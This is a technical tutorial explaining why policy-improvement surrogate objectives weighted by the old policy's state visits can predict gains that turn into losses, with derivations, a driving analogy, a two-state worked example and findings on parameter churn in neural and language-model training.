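# How surrogate objectives weighted by the old policy's states can mislead policy improvement

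## Policies, state visits and the surrogate objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the total reward. Collecting experience usually takes the most resources, so many methods evaluate a candidate rule using experience collected with the existing one. The formula they use for this is called a surrogate objective. It measures how much better the candidate would act in the situations the existing rule encountered. But a candidate that acts differently will also encounter different situations, and the surrogate doesn't account for this change, so it can predict a large improvement while actual performance falls.

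### States, actions and returns

A driver goes home from work every evening. The *state* is where the car is (strictly, everything about the situation that affects what happens next). An *action* is a choice of road. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here the negative of the minutes spent on that stretch of road. The driver's habits are the *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a 35-minute drive has a return of −35. Because traffic and the driver's choices vary, the goal is to raise the expected return, which is the average over many evenings.

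Some tasks never end, and their rewards could add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A task with a definite end, such as a drive home, doesn't need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

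### Value, advantage and occupancy

The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the driver keeps following the policy. If the driver has, on average, 22 minutes still to go from a certain junction, the junction's value is −22.

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The drive home from the junction takes 20 minutes by the motorway and 30 by the back road, so the action values are −20 and −30. The driver takes the motorway 80% of the time, so the average drive takes $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 30 = 22$ minutes.

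The *advantage* is the difference between the two, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It measures how much better things go if the driver does $a$ here once than if the driver acts as usual. It is +2 minutes for the motorway and −8 for the back road. Weighted by how often the driver takes each road, the average advantage is zero ($0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 0$). The same holds in every state and for every policy, when the actions are weighted by that policy's own probabilities.

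The *occupancy* $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to a state, discounted where there is a discount factor:

$$d(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \Pr(\text{the state at step } t \text{ is } s).$$

If the driver passes through the junction once on three evenings out of five, the junction's occupancy is 0.6. Occupancy is the average number of visits per evening, not a probability, so it can exceed one. A roundabout that the driver always circles twice has an occupancy of 2.

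### The surrogate gain

Now the driver considers taking the motorway 90% of the time instead of 80%. The *old policy*, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the one that generated the data. The *new policy*, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, is the candidate. In each state, the average of the old policy's advantages over the new policy's choices is the *expected advantage*,

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a),$$

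which at the junction is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1$ minute. The *surrogate gain* multiplies each state's expected advantage by the old policy's visits and adds up the results:

$$\text{surrogate gain} = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

The junction contributes $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ minutes per evening.

The *true gain* is the new policy's expected return minus the old policy's. It equals the same sum with $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ in place of $d_{\text{old}}(s)$, so with exact advantages the only source of error is the *state-distribution shift*, the change in occupancy that comes with changing the policy. The advantages assume that the driver returns to the old policy after a single action, but this assumption adds no error.

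Everything in the surrogate except $\pi_{\text{new}}$ comes from old data. Say the driver has a log of 100 evenings with 60 passes through the junction, 48 by motorway and 12 by the back road, and arrival times from which to estimate the advantages. The log has the actions in the wrong proportions for the new policy, but reweighting fixes that. The weight is the *probability ratio*, the new policy's probability of the sampled action divided by the old policy's:

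$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's is $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ for the motorway and $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ for the back road. Reweighting the log by these ratios gives $(48 \times 1.125 \times 2 - 12 \times 0.5 \times 8)/100 = 0.6$ minutes, the same figure as before, without any new trips. This works only if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take, because reweighting cannot recover actions missing from the log.

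The ratio corrects for the changed choice within a state, but not for how often the policy visits that state. Suppose the new policy also changes a turning nearer the office, so that the driver now reaches the junction on nine evenings in ten. The log still holds 60 passes, so the junction still contributes 0.6 minutes to the surrogate gain, although it contributes 0.9 to the true gain. In this case the surrogate understates the gain, which happens to be harmless. To learn the new occupancy, one would have to drive the new way for a while or have a good model of the roads, and then repeat the process for each further candidate an optimiser tries.

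### Measuring how far two policies differ

A small change in policy only slightly changes how often each state is visited, so the methods below all need to measure the size of a policy change. The two standard measures both compare the old and new policies' action probabilities in a single state.

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. Between the driver's old habits (0.8, 0.2) and the new ones (0.9, 0.1), it is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, which means a tenth of the probability has moved from one road to the other. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common.

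The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them here gives about 0.037. If the new policy never took the back road, the total variation distance would be only 0.2, but the KL divergence in the original order would be infinite because the old policy sometimes takes that road. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence, so limiting KL also limits total variation.

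Total variation is also half the average of $|r - 1|$ over the old policy's actions, but the ratio for one sampled action can be a poor guide to it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for language models, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). A rare token that goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, though less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. A dominant token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81, which is much closer to 1, though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens.

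### From policy advantage to language models

The surrogate goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), who called it the policy advantage in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a remedy for greedy methods, which switch entirely to the actions that look best and can make a policy much worse when the estimates are inaccurate. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes the candidate's action probabilities, with weight $\alpha$, and the old policy's, with weight $1 - \alpha$. The change in performance is proportional to $\alpha$ times the policy advantage, plus an error of order $\alpha^2$. So if the policy advantage is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ improves performance. Kakade and Langford warned that at $\alpha = 1$, "significant degradation could occur".

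Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to neural networks in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO). Their objective keeps the old visit frequencies, "ignoring changes in state visitation density due to changes in the policy". They accepted this for two reasons. The new frequencies depend on the new policy in a complicated way, which makes the exact expression hard to optimise directly. The surrogate also matches the true return in both value and slope at the old policy, because close to that policy the visits have barely shifted and $g(s)$ is close to zero, so the error is the product of two small numbers. As Schulman and colleagues pointed out, this match does not show how big a step to take. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate within a *trust region*, a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one before new data come in. In practice the limit is on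 the average KL divergence over the old policy's states.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, keeps the surrogate but drops the explicit constraint. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, instead clip the probability ratio, so that once it leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that would raise the objective, moving it further gains nothing. PPO is designed to make several passes of optimisation over the same batch, and with each pass the new policy can drift further from the policy that produced the states. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, while the surrogate with no safeguard averaged −0.39. A very low score on one task, a running robot called half cheetah, brought the second average below zero. Unchecked maximisation of the surrogate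 can therefore end up worse than acting at random, but this result does not establish that shifted state visits were the cause, because the advantages were also estimates and errors in them could do similar damage.

PPO and its variants now dominate reinforcement learning for language models, and Qi and colleagues call PPO the de facto standard. The vocabulary carries over with little change. The action is the next token, and the state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the chosen token completely determines the next state. Rewards are normally not discounted, and a response can pass through a given prefix only once, so the occupancy of a prefix is the probability of producing it. The old policy is often called the *rollout policy*, where a rollout is one sampled response. In *Trust Region Masking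 for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly follow Kakade and Langford in defining their surrogate for this setting.

The most widely used variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets that score as its advantage, a rough, rescaled estimate of $A_{\text{old}}$. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the responses, the old probabilities and the advantages as fixed while the optimiser updates the new policy.

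Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that several updates per batch are now common practice. They also tested how much the ratio matters as a correction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with two updates per batch. Training stayed about as stable when they removed the ratio as a weight but kept the clipping, and it became unstable when they removed the clipping. The first result is less surprising given that the first update on each batch starts from a ratio of exactly one, so there is little to correct. Most of these systems use few updates per batch, and Zhang and colleagues limit their finding to that regime.

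These papers normalise occupancy differently, so their formulas are not directly comparable. In what follows, $d(s)$ is the plain discounted count of visits to $s$, as in the TRPO paper. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ over all states. Qi and colleagues, in their account of the classical theory, scale the visits to add up to one, so their surrogate has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. Kakade and Langford scale both the visits and the values by $1-\gamma$, so at the same $\gamma$ a surrogate gain of 10 becomes a policy advantage of 0.001 in their units. The TRPO paper also adds the old policy's return, so its surrogate estimates the new policy's return rather than the gain. These conventions can greatly change the size of the same prediction, but they don't change which policy looks best.

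If the surrogate gain is positive for a small enough step, the true gain is positive too. But training takes steps of finite size, often several on one batch, towards the policy that maximizes the surrogate. With these larger steps, the surrogate gain can be positive when the true gain is not.

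## The exact gap between predicted and true gain

The surrogate gain and the true gain differ only in whether they are weighted by the old policy's state visits or the new policy's, so the gap between them has a short exact formula. This formula shows when the gap is small and what must happen for a predicted gain to become a loss. The derivation starts with the formula for the true gain, which must be proved first.

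### The performance difference lemma

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy. For any two policies that start from the same states,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\, g(s).$$

Kakade and Langford proved this identity, now called the performance difference lemma, in their 2002 paper. At first it looks too simple, because the old policy's advantage function measures the effect of deviating from that policy for only one action, while the new policy may deviate at every step.

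Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, resolves the puzzle by switching policies one step at a time. Suppose the driver makes the first $t$ decisions by the new policy and all later ones by the old. At $t = 0$ this is the old policy, and as $t$ grows it approaches the new one. Raising $t$ by one changes a single decision. The driver reaches that decision by following the new policy, so the new policy determines how likely each state is. Afterwards the driver follows the old policy, as the old advantages assume. The expected return therefore changes by $\gamma^t$ times the average of $g(s)$ over the states that the new policy reaches at step $t$. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the right-hand side of the lemma.

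The standard proof does the same thing with algebra. With $V$ for the old policy's value and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the definition of the advantage gives

$$A_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \,\big],$$

where the average is over whatever chance decides after the action. Now let the new policy run for $T$ steps and add up the discounted terms inside the brackets:

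$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^T V(s_T) \;-\; V(s_0).$$

Each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel (the sum telescopes). The term $\gamma^T V(s_T)$ vanishes as $T$ grows, either because discounting shrinks it to zero or because the task has ended and no reward remains. That leaves the return minus $V(s_0)$. Averaged over many runs of the new policy, the return is $J(\pi_{\text{new}})$. The average of $V(s_0)$ is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$, because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy.

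One evening's drive shows the cancellation. With the old habits, the drive home from the office takes 35 minutes on average. The driver reaches the junction after 10 minutes, and the rest of the drive takes 22 minutes on average with the old habits, so the expected total has dropped to 32, a gain of 3. The driver then takes the motorway and gets home in 20 minutes instead of 22, a gain of 2. The two gains add up to 5 minutes, the difference between the expected 35 minutes and the actual 30. Part of each gain may be luck with the traffic, but luck averages out over many evenings and leaves the advantages.

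The last step is to group the terms by state instead of by time. The new policy's average advantage at each visit to $s$ is $g(s)$, and the discounted number of visits is $d_{\text{new}}(s)$. The proof does not require the two policies to be similar.

### A change in visits times a change in actions

Subtracting the surrogate gain from the true gain gives the exact error:

$$\text{true gain} - \text{surrogate gain} = \sum_s \big( d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s) \big)\, g(s).$$

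The driver reaches the junction on nine evenings in ten instead of six, and $g = 1$ minute there, so the junction contributes $(0.9 - 0.6) \times 1 = 0.3$ minutes to the error.

Since the old policy's advantages average to zero under its own action probabilities, $g(s)$ is zero wherever the two policies choose alike, and subtracting that zero average from $g(s)$ changes nothing. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, use this in an appendix to put the error into a more revealing form:

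$$\sum_s \big( d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s) \big) \sum_a \big( \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \big)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

A state adds to the error only if the new policy both visits it at a different rate and acts differently there. The driver leaves the office exactly once every evening, so even a complete change in what the driver does at the office exit adds no error. The surrogate is exact in a task with a single decision, and also when $\gamma = 0$, because then only the starting states count.

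The surrogate also makes no error in a state where the new policy acts as the old one did, even if the new policy visits that state ten times as often. The advantages of the earlier actions already include the value of reaching that state and then following the old policy, but not the change in value from acting differently there.

In a discounted task that never ends, the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so if one state gains visits, others must lose the same amount. If $g(s)$ were the same in every state, these changes would cancel and the surrogate would be exact, however far the visits moved. The surrogate's error therefore depends on $g$ only through its differences between states. The total is not fixed in tasks that end, because a new policy can make the whole run longer or shorter.

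How a change in actions becomes a change in visits follows from a matrix identity that Schulman and colleagues use in the second of their two proofs in the TRPO paper. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two policies, and let $\Delta = P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}$. Let $G = I + \gamma P_{\text{old}} + (\gamma P_{\text{old}})^2 + \dots$, which counts the discounted visits that the old policy would go on to make from a given state. Then, with the occupancies as column vectors,

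$$d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}} = \gamma\, G\, \Delta\, d_{\text{new}}.$$

Read from right to left, the terms start with the states the new policy visits. The new policy's changed choices there redirect some of the visits, and $G$ accounts for all the later states those visits would reach under the old policy. A changed choice at one state can therefore change how often the agent visits many later states, including states where the policy itself is unchanged.

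### Why the error is second order

For small steps, the change in visits and $g(s)$ are each roughly proportional to the size of the policy change. The error depends on their product, so it shrinks with the square of the step size.

This is easy to check in conservative policy iteration, which mixes the candidate policy into the old one with weight $\alpha$. The old policy's share of the mixture has zero average advantage, so $g(s)$ and the surrogate gain are both exactly $\alpha$ times their values for the pure candidate. The change in visits is also roughly proportional to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the predicted gain to a tenth and the error to about a hundredth.

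In their first proof, Schulman and colleagues use probability to explain the square. Two drivers, one following each policy, use the same random numbers, so they make the same choice whenever the policies allow it. They stay in the same state until they first disagree. The surrogate can be wrong at a later step only if the drivers have already disagreed, so that their states can differ, and the new policy also departs from the old one at that step, since otherwise $g$ would be zero. If the chance of a disagreement at any one step is at most $\alpha$, the chance of two disagreements within a fixed number of steps is of order $\alpha^2$.

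The error multiplies two factors that are both zero at the old policy, so the error is zero there and, by the product rule, so is its derivative. The surrogate therefore matches the true return in value and slope at that point, and a small enough step in a direction where the surrogate rises at a nonzero rate also raises the true return.

The surrogate alone doesn't show how small a step must be to improve the policy. Along a given direction, a step of size $\alpha$ has a surrogate gain of about $b\alpha$ and a true gain of about $b\alpha - c\alpha^2$, so when $c$ is positive the true gain returns to zero at around $\alpha = b/c$. Data from the old policy determine the slope $b$. The curvature $c$ depends on which states the new policy visits and how well it acts there, but the surrogate ignores the change in visits. With $b = 1$, the surrogate is the same straight line whether $c$ is 2 or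 200, but the break-even step is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

This gap matters for PPO, which makes repeated passes over one batch. With exact advantages, the first step is in a direction that improves the true return. By the second step, the policy has changed, and the surrogate's gradient no longer matches the gradient of the true return.

The slope can also mislead in the opposite way, by being close to zero when much better policies exist. If the new policy in the lemma is optimal, the old policy's shortfall is a sum of advantages over the states that the *optimal* policy visits, whereas the slope sums them over the states that the *old* policy visits. Kakade calls this the "mismeasure" problem. In an example from Kakade and Langford, states form a chain with the goal at the right end. Two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. When the chain has length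 50, a policy that chooses among the actions with equal probability needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, although always going right would reach the goal quickly.

### When the surrogate cannot mislead

Occupancies are never negative, so if $g(s)$ is zero or more at every state, every term in the lemma is zero or more. The true gain is then also zero or more, however much the state visits change. The size of the predicted gain may still be badly wrong, but the new policy will be no worse than the old one from any starting state, because the argument doesn't depend on the starting state.

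Exact policy iteration, the classical method for small problems, always meets this condition. It computes every advantage of the current policy, then switches to the action with the largest advantage in each state. Because the advantages average to zero under the current policy, the largest can't be below zero, so $g(s) \ge 0$ everywhere. The return strictly rises if $g$ is positive at any state the new policy visits. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, the lemma implies that no other policy can have a positive gain, so the current policy is optimal. Policy iteration takes very large steps without a trust region, so a big change in behaviour does not by itself lower the return.

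Maximising the surrogate is the same as policy iteration, and therefore safe, if the advantages are exact, the policy has separate probabilities for every state, and the old policy visits every state at least occasionally. Under these conditions, each state has its own term in the surrogate, with a positive weight, and the best choice in each term is the action with the largest advantage.

In large problems these assumptions fail. The surrogate gives zero weight to a state with no old visits, so the choice of action there doesn't affect its value, and the optimiser may leave the policy with a terrible action. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that improves its choices in common states can worsen them in rare ones, and the surrogate still increases if the rare states were rare enough in the old data. Advantages estimated from a finite log also contain errors,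 which can make a bad action look good. Schulman and colleagues consider some states with negative $g$ typically unavoidable once there are estimation and approximation errors. They offer no way to check for such states, and a check would need accurate advantages even in states the old policy rarely visited.

When a prediction is too high, at least one state must contribute a negative term to the error formula. A state's term is negative only if $g(s)$ is negative and the new policy visits the state more often than the old policy did, or if $g(s)$ is positive and the new policy visits it less often. Hessel and colleagues describe the first case when they warn that performance can fall if training has not covered a state and the new policy makes that state more likely.

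In the second case, the new policy acts better in a state but visits it less often. If the driver handled the junction better but now came through it on only one evening in ten, the junction would contribute 0.1 minutes to the true gain, against 0.6 in the prediction. Lost visits can shrink the gain but can't make it negative on their own. For the true gain to be negative, the new policy must also visit some state where $g$ is negative, though it need not visit that state more often than the old policy did.

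### Wrong state weights or outdated advantages

There is a second exact formula for the same error, which Tomczak, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling*, obtained by exchanging the two policies. The lemma holds for any pair, so one can start from the new policy and ask what a return to the old one would cost. This gives a sum over the *old* policy's visits with the *new* policy's advantages. Reversing the sign and simplifying,

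$$\text{true gain} = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \big( \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \big)\, Q_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

The surrogate gain is the same expression with $Q_{\text{old}}$ in place of $Q_{\text{new}}$. The error is therefore

$$\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \big( \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \big) \big( Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) \big).$$

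In this version, the surrogate's state weights are correct, but its action values are out of date. They measure the value of taking each action and then following the old policy, but the new policy will act differently later on. This problem is separate from estimation noise, since even exact action values for the old policy would be out of date.

The two versions always agree on the total but can assign it to different states. The first version assigned the 0.3-minute error in the driver's predicted gain to the junction, which received 0.3 more visits, each worth a minute. The second assigns it to the turning near the office. The driver takes the road from there to the junction 0.3 times more often, and that road is now worth a minute more than estimated from the log because the driver has become better at the junction. The junction needs no correction because both roads from it lead straight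 home, so no later decision can change their values.

A small task from Hessel and colleagues shows that outdated values can do real damage. A player chooses up or down twice. Going up first gives a reward of 1, after which up gives −1 and down gives 1. Going down first gives 0, after which up gives 1 and down gives −1. The player can't tell the situations apart, so it must go up with the same probability at every choice. If that probability is one half, the expected return is 0.5.

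The surrogate built from that policy is largest for always going up, where it predicts a return of 1, but the true return is 0. The old action values assume a coin toss at the second choice, which gives an average reward of 0, whereas a player who always goes up always gets a reward of −1 there. Always going up also doubles the visits to the situation where "up" is bad and eliminates visits to the one where it is good, so both kinds of harmful term are present at once. Neither situation was rare under the old policy. Hessel and colleagues show that the best policy goes up with probability 5/8, for a return of about 0.56, and note that unrestrained maximisation on old advantages pushes a policy towards a deterministic one.

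Each version of the error corresponds to a different remedy, either reweighting the states to match the new policy's visits or replacing the old policy's action values with the new policy's. Only one is needed, because applying both would count the same change twice and generally give another wrong answer. Both remedies require information about a policy that has not yet run, and Tomczak and colleagues point out that the new policy's action values are hard to estimate directly in practice.

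## How a rarely visited state turns a predicted gain into a loss

The surrogate is exact in a task with a single decision, so the simplest task in which it can fail has two. In state 1, going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, while going right gives no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives a reward of −10, and either choice ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The policy has one parameter, $p$, the probability of going right in each state. The old policy has $p = 0.01$, so it nearly always goes left in state 1 and receives 0.5.

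The best plan is to go right and then left, for a reward of 1. A policy with only one parameter can't do this reliably, because whatever makes it go right in state 1 also makes it go right in state 2.

### The predicted gain and the true gain

The expected return is

$$J(p) = 0.5(1-p) + p\,\big[(1-p) - 10p\big] = 0.5 + 0.5p - 11p^2,$$

which is 0.5039 for the old policy.

Under the old policy, state 2 is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.89$. That is better than the 0.5 for going left, so going right in state 1 has an advantage of $0.89 - 0.5039 = 0.3861$, and going left has one of −0.0039. In state 2 the advantages are 0.11 for left and −10.89 for right. Averaging them over the new policy's choices gives

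$$g(1) = 0.39\,(p - 0.01), \qquad g(2) = -11\,(p - 0.01).$$

The old policy visits state 1 in every episode and state 2 in one episode out of a hundred. The surrogate gain is therefore

$$1 \times 0.39\,(p - 0.01) \;-\; 0.01 \times 11\,(p - 0.01) = 0.28\,(p - 0.01).$$

This is a rising straight line, so its maximum is at $p = 1$, where the predicted gain is 0.277. But a policy with $p = 1$ goes right twice in every episode and always receives −10, so the true change is −10.50.

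| At $p = 1$ | Old visits | New visits | $g(s)$ | Share of surrogate gain | Share of true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| State 2 | 0.01 | 1 | −10.89 | −0.109 | −10.89 |
| Total | | | | 0.277 | −10.50 |

Both values of $g$ in the table are exact, but the surrogate multiplies the large loss in state 2 by 0.01, even though the new policy will visit that state every time.

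Only state 2 gains visits, from 0.01 to $p$, so the error formula has a single term:

$$(p - 0.01) \times \big(-11\,(p - 0.01)\big) = -11\,(p - 0.01)^2.$$

Close to the old policy, the gap between the predicted and true gains is tiny. Moving to $p = 0.02$ has a predicted gain of 0.0028 and a true gain of 0.0017. The true return peaks at about $p = 0.023$, and beyond about $p = 0.035$ the new policy is worse than the old one. At $p = 0.1$ the predicted gain is 0.025, but the true change is −0.064. At $p = 0.5$ the predicted gain is 0.137 and the true change is −2.50.

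Collecting new data and maximising again doesn't fix this. If the old policy has parameter $q$, the same calculation gives a surrogate gain of $(0.5 - 22q)(p - q)$. At $q = 1$ the slope is −21.5, so the maximiser is $p = 0$, with a return of 0.5. At $q = 0$ the slope is 0.5, so the maximiser is $p = 1$ again. The return therefore alternates between −10 and 0.5, even though the surrogate predicts a gain at every step. A learner that moves $p$ only slightly each time does end up near the best value, because the slope is positive when $q$ is below 0.0227 and negative when it is above.

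### What a batch of 1,000 episodes contains

This failure occurs even with exact advantages, and estimating them from samples usually makes it worse. The old policy goes right twice with probability $0.01 \times 0.01$, or once in 10,000 episodes. A batch of 1,000 episodes contains no −10 with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, which is about 90%.

In a typical batch, about ten episodes reach state 2 and all ten receive a reward of 1, so state 2 appears to be worth 1 instead of 0.89. The log contains only the action "left" there, and its estimated advantage is zero, so state 2 adds nothing to the estimated surrogate. The estimated gain is $0.5(p - 0.01)$, or 0.495 at $p = 1$, and omits the −0.109 that state 2 contributes in the table.

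A batch that contains a −10 leads to the opposite mistake. If one of ten visits to state 2 ends in −10, the state appears to be worth −0.1, and the estimated slope is −1.6. The maximiser is then $p = 0$, which gives up the small benefit of sometimes going right. Over many batches the estimates average to roughly the correct slope of 0.28, but the learner updates on one batch at a time. The learner would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one −10.

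Sampling can also prevent recovery. At exactly $p = 1$, every episode returns −10, so all the estimated advantages are zero and the learner gets no signal to turn back. At $p = 0.99$, a few episodes would still go left and show that going left is better.

### Separate choices at each state

Now give the policy two separate probabilities of going right, $p_1$ in state 1 and $p_2$ in state 2. With exact advantages, the surrogate gain is

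$$0.39\,(p_1 - 0.01) - 0.11\,(p_2 - 0.01).$$

Its maximum is at $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, which is the best plan, with a return of 1. The predicted gain is 0.387 and the true gain is 0.496. The weight on state 2 is still wrong by a factor of 100, but this only makes the prediction too low, because any positive weight leads to the right choice in that state.

A learner can do well even if the log contains no reward of −10. With no evidence about going right in state 2, it could leave $p_2$ at 0.01 and set $p_1$ to 1, for a return of 0.89. The extra visits to state 2 do no harm because the policy acts no worse there than before.

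Using one number for both states is an extreme case, but the failure occurs even with very little sharing. Suppose the probabilities are separate except that 4% of any change in $p_1$ carries over to $p_2$. When $p_1$ goes from 0.01 to 1, $p_2$ goes from 0.01 to about 0.05. The surrogate still predicts a gain of 0.38, but the return falls from 0.504 to 0.454. The break-even carry-over is only about 3.5% because the penalty in state 2 is so large compared with the benefit in state 1.

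A policy can start to act badly at a rare state because it shares parameters between that state and common ones, because it gets no training signal there, or because its advantage estimates there are wrong.

### Parameters shared with common states

A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so training on a batch also changes its outputs at states outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) calls this change *churn*.

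For language models, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this effect. Suppose a small update trains on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The log-probability of another response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta \,\big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \big)\, A(x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The dot product of the two gradients measures how far the two probabilities depend on the same parameters in the same way. The advantage in the formula is that of the response in the batch. The advantage of $y'$ does not appear, so a good result for $y$ can make $y'$ more likely even if $y'$ is a terrible response to its own prompt.

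In the one-parameter example, going right has an advantage of 0.386 in state 1. Training on that advantage also raises the probability of going right in state 2, where the advantage is −10.89. The change carries over fully because both states share the single parameter $p$, which makes their gradients identical. In a table with a separate entry for each state, the gradients of different states have a dot product of zero, so nothing carries over. Neural networks are somewhere in between, and a carry-over of a few per cent was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

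Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much behaviour changes in practice. They studied Atari-playing agents that estimate the value of each action and prefer the one with the highest estimate. In one standard agent, a single update on 32 stored transitions changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10%, the median answer was 1,000. Holding the distribution of training data fixed made little difference to this churn, but replacing deep learning with a linear model greatly reduced it.

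Churn can fade during training. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes policies as stabilising over time, which leaves the data close to stationary. But Schaul and colleagues found about 5% churn per update late in training, after scores had stopped improving.

These figures don't measure whether the changes hurt performance. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change in the estimates can switch which one is preferred, and churn fell substantially under a method that widens the gaps between values. Schaul and colleagues argue that churn can be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. When they removed both churn and deliberate random actions from an agent's behaviour, its performance collapsed in most games.

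Tang and Berseth have better evidence of harm, because they reduced churn and measured the effect on returns. They penalised changes to the network's outputs on one batch of states while it trained on another. The penalty improved PPO's returns on most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. For a four-legged robot whose controller was four times the usual width, the average return rose from about 3,010 to 4,920. But both batches come from the same data, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain behaviour at states missing from that data.

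Training a language model on some problems can similarly hurt its performance on others. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with an automatic check that marked each answer right or wrong. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the original model had produced for other problems. Average accuracy rose, but the models solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the many-attempts score fell in ten cases and rose in two.

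One detail of the Minerva results closely resembles the shared $p$. The Qwen model that Nguyen and colleagues trained could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the model gradually switched to it during training. The switch carried over to Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate, and performance on the problems that suited code fell.

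*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a sharper case. Retraining a model on a single problem raised its score on that problem from 11 correct answers out of 16 to 16 out of 16, but its score on a family of problems it had previously mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64. The average over the full test set fell only from 80.2 to 78.5, so most of the damage would not show in the average.

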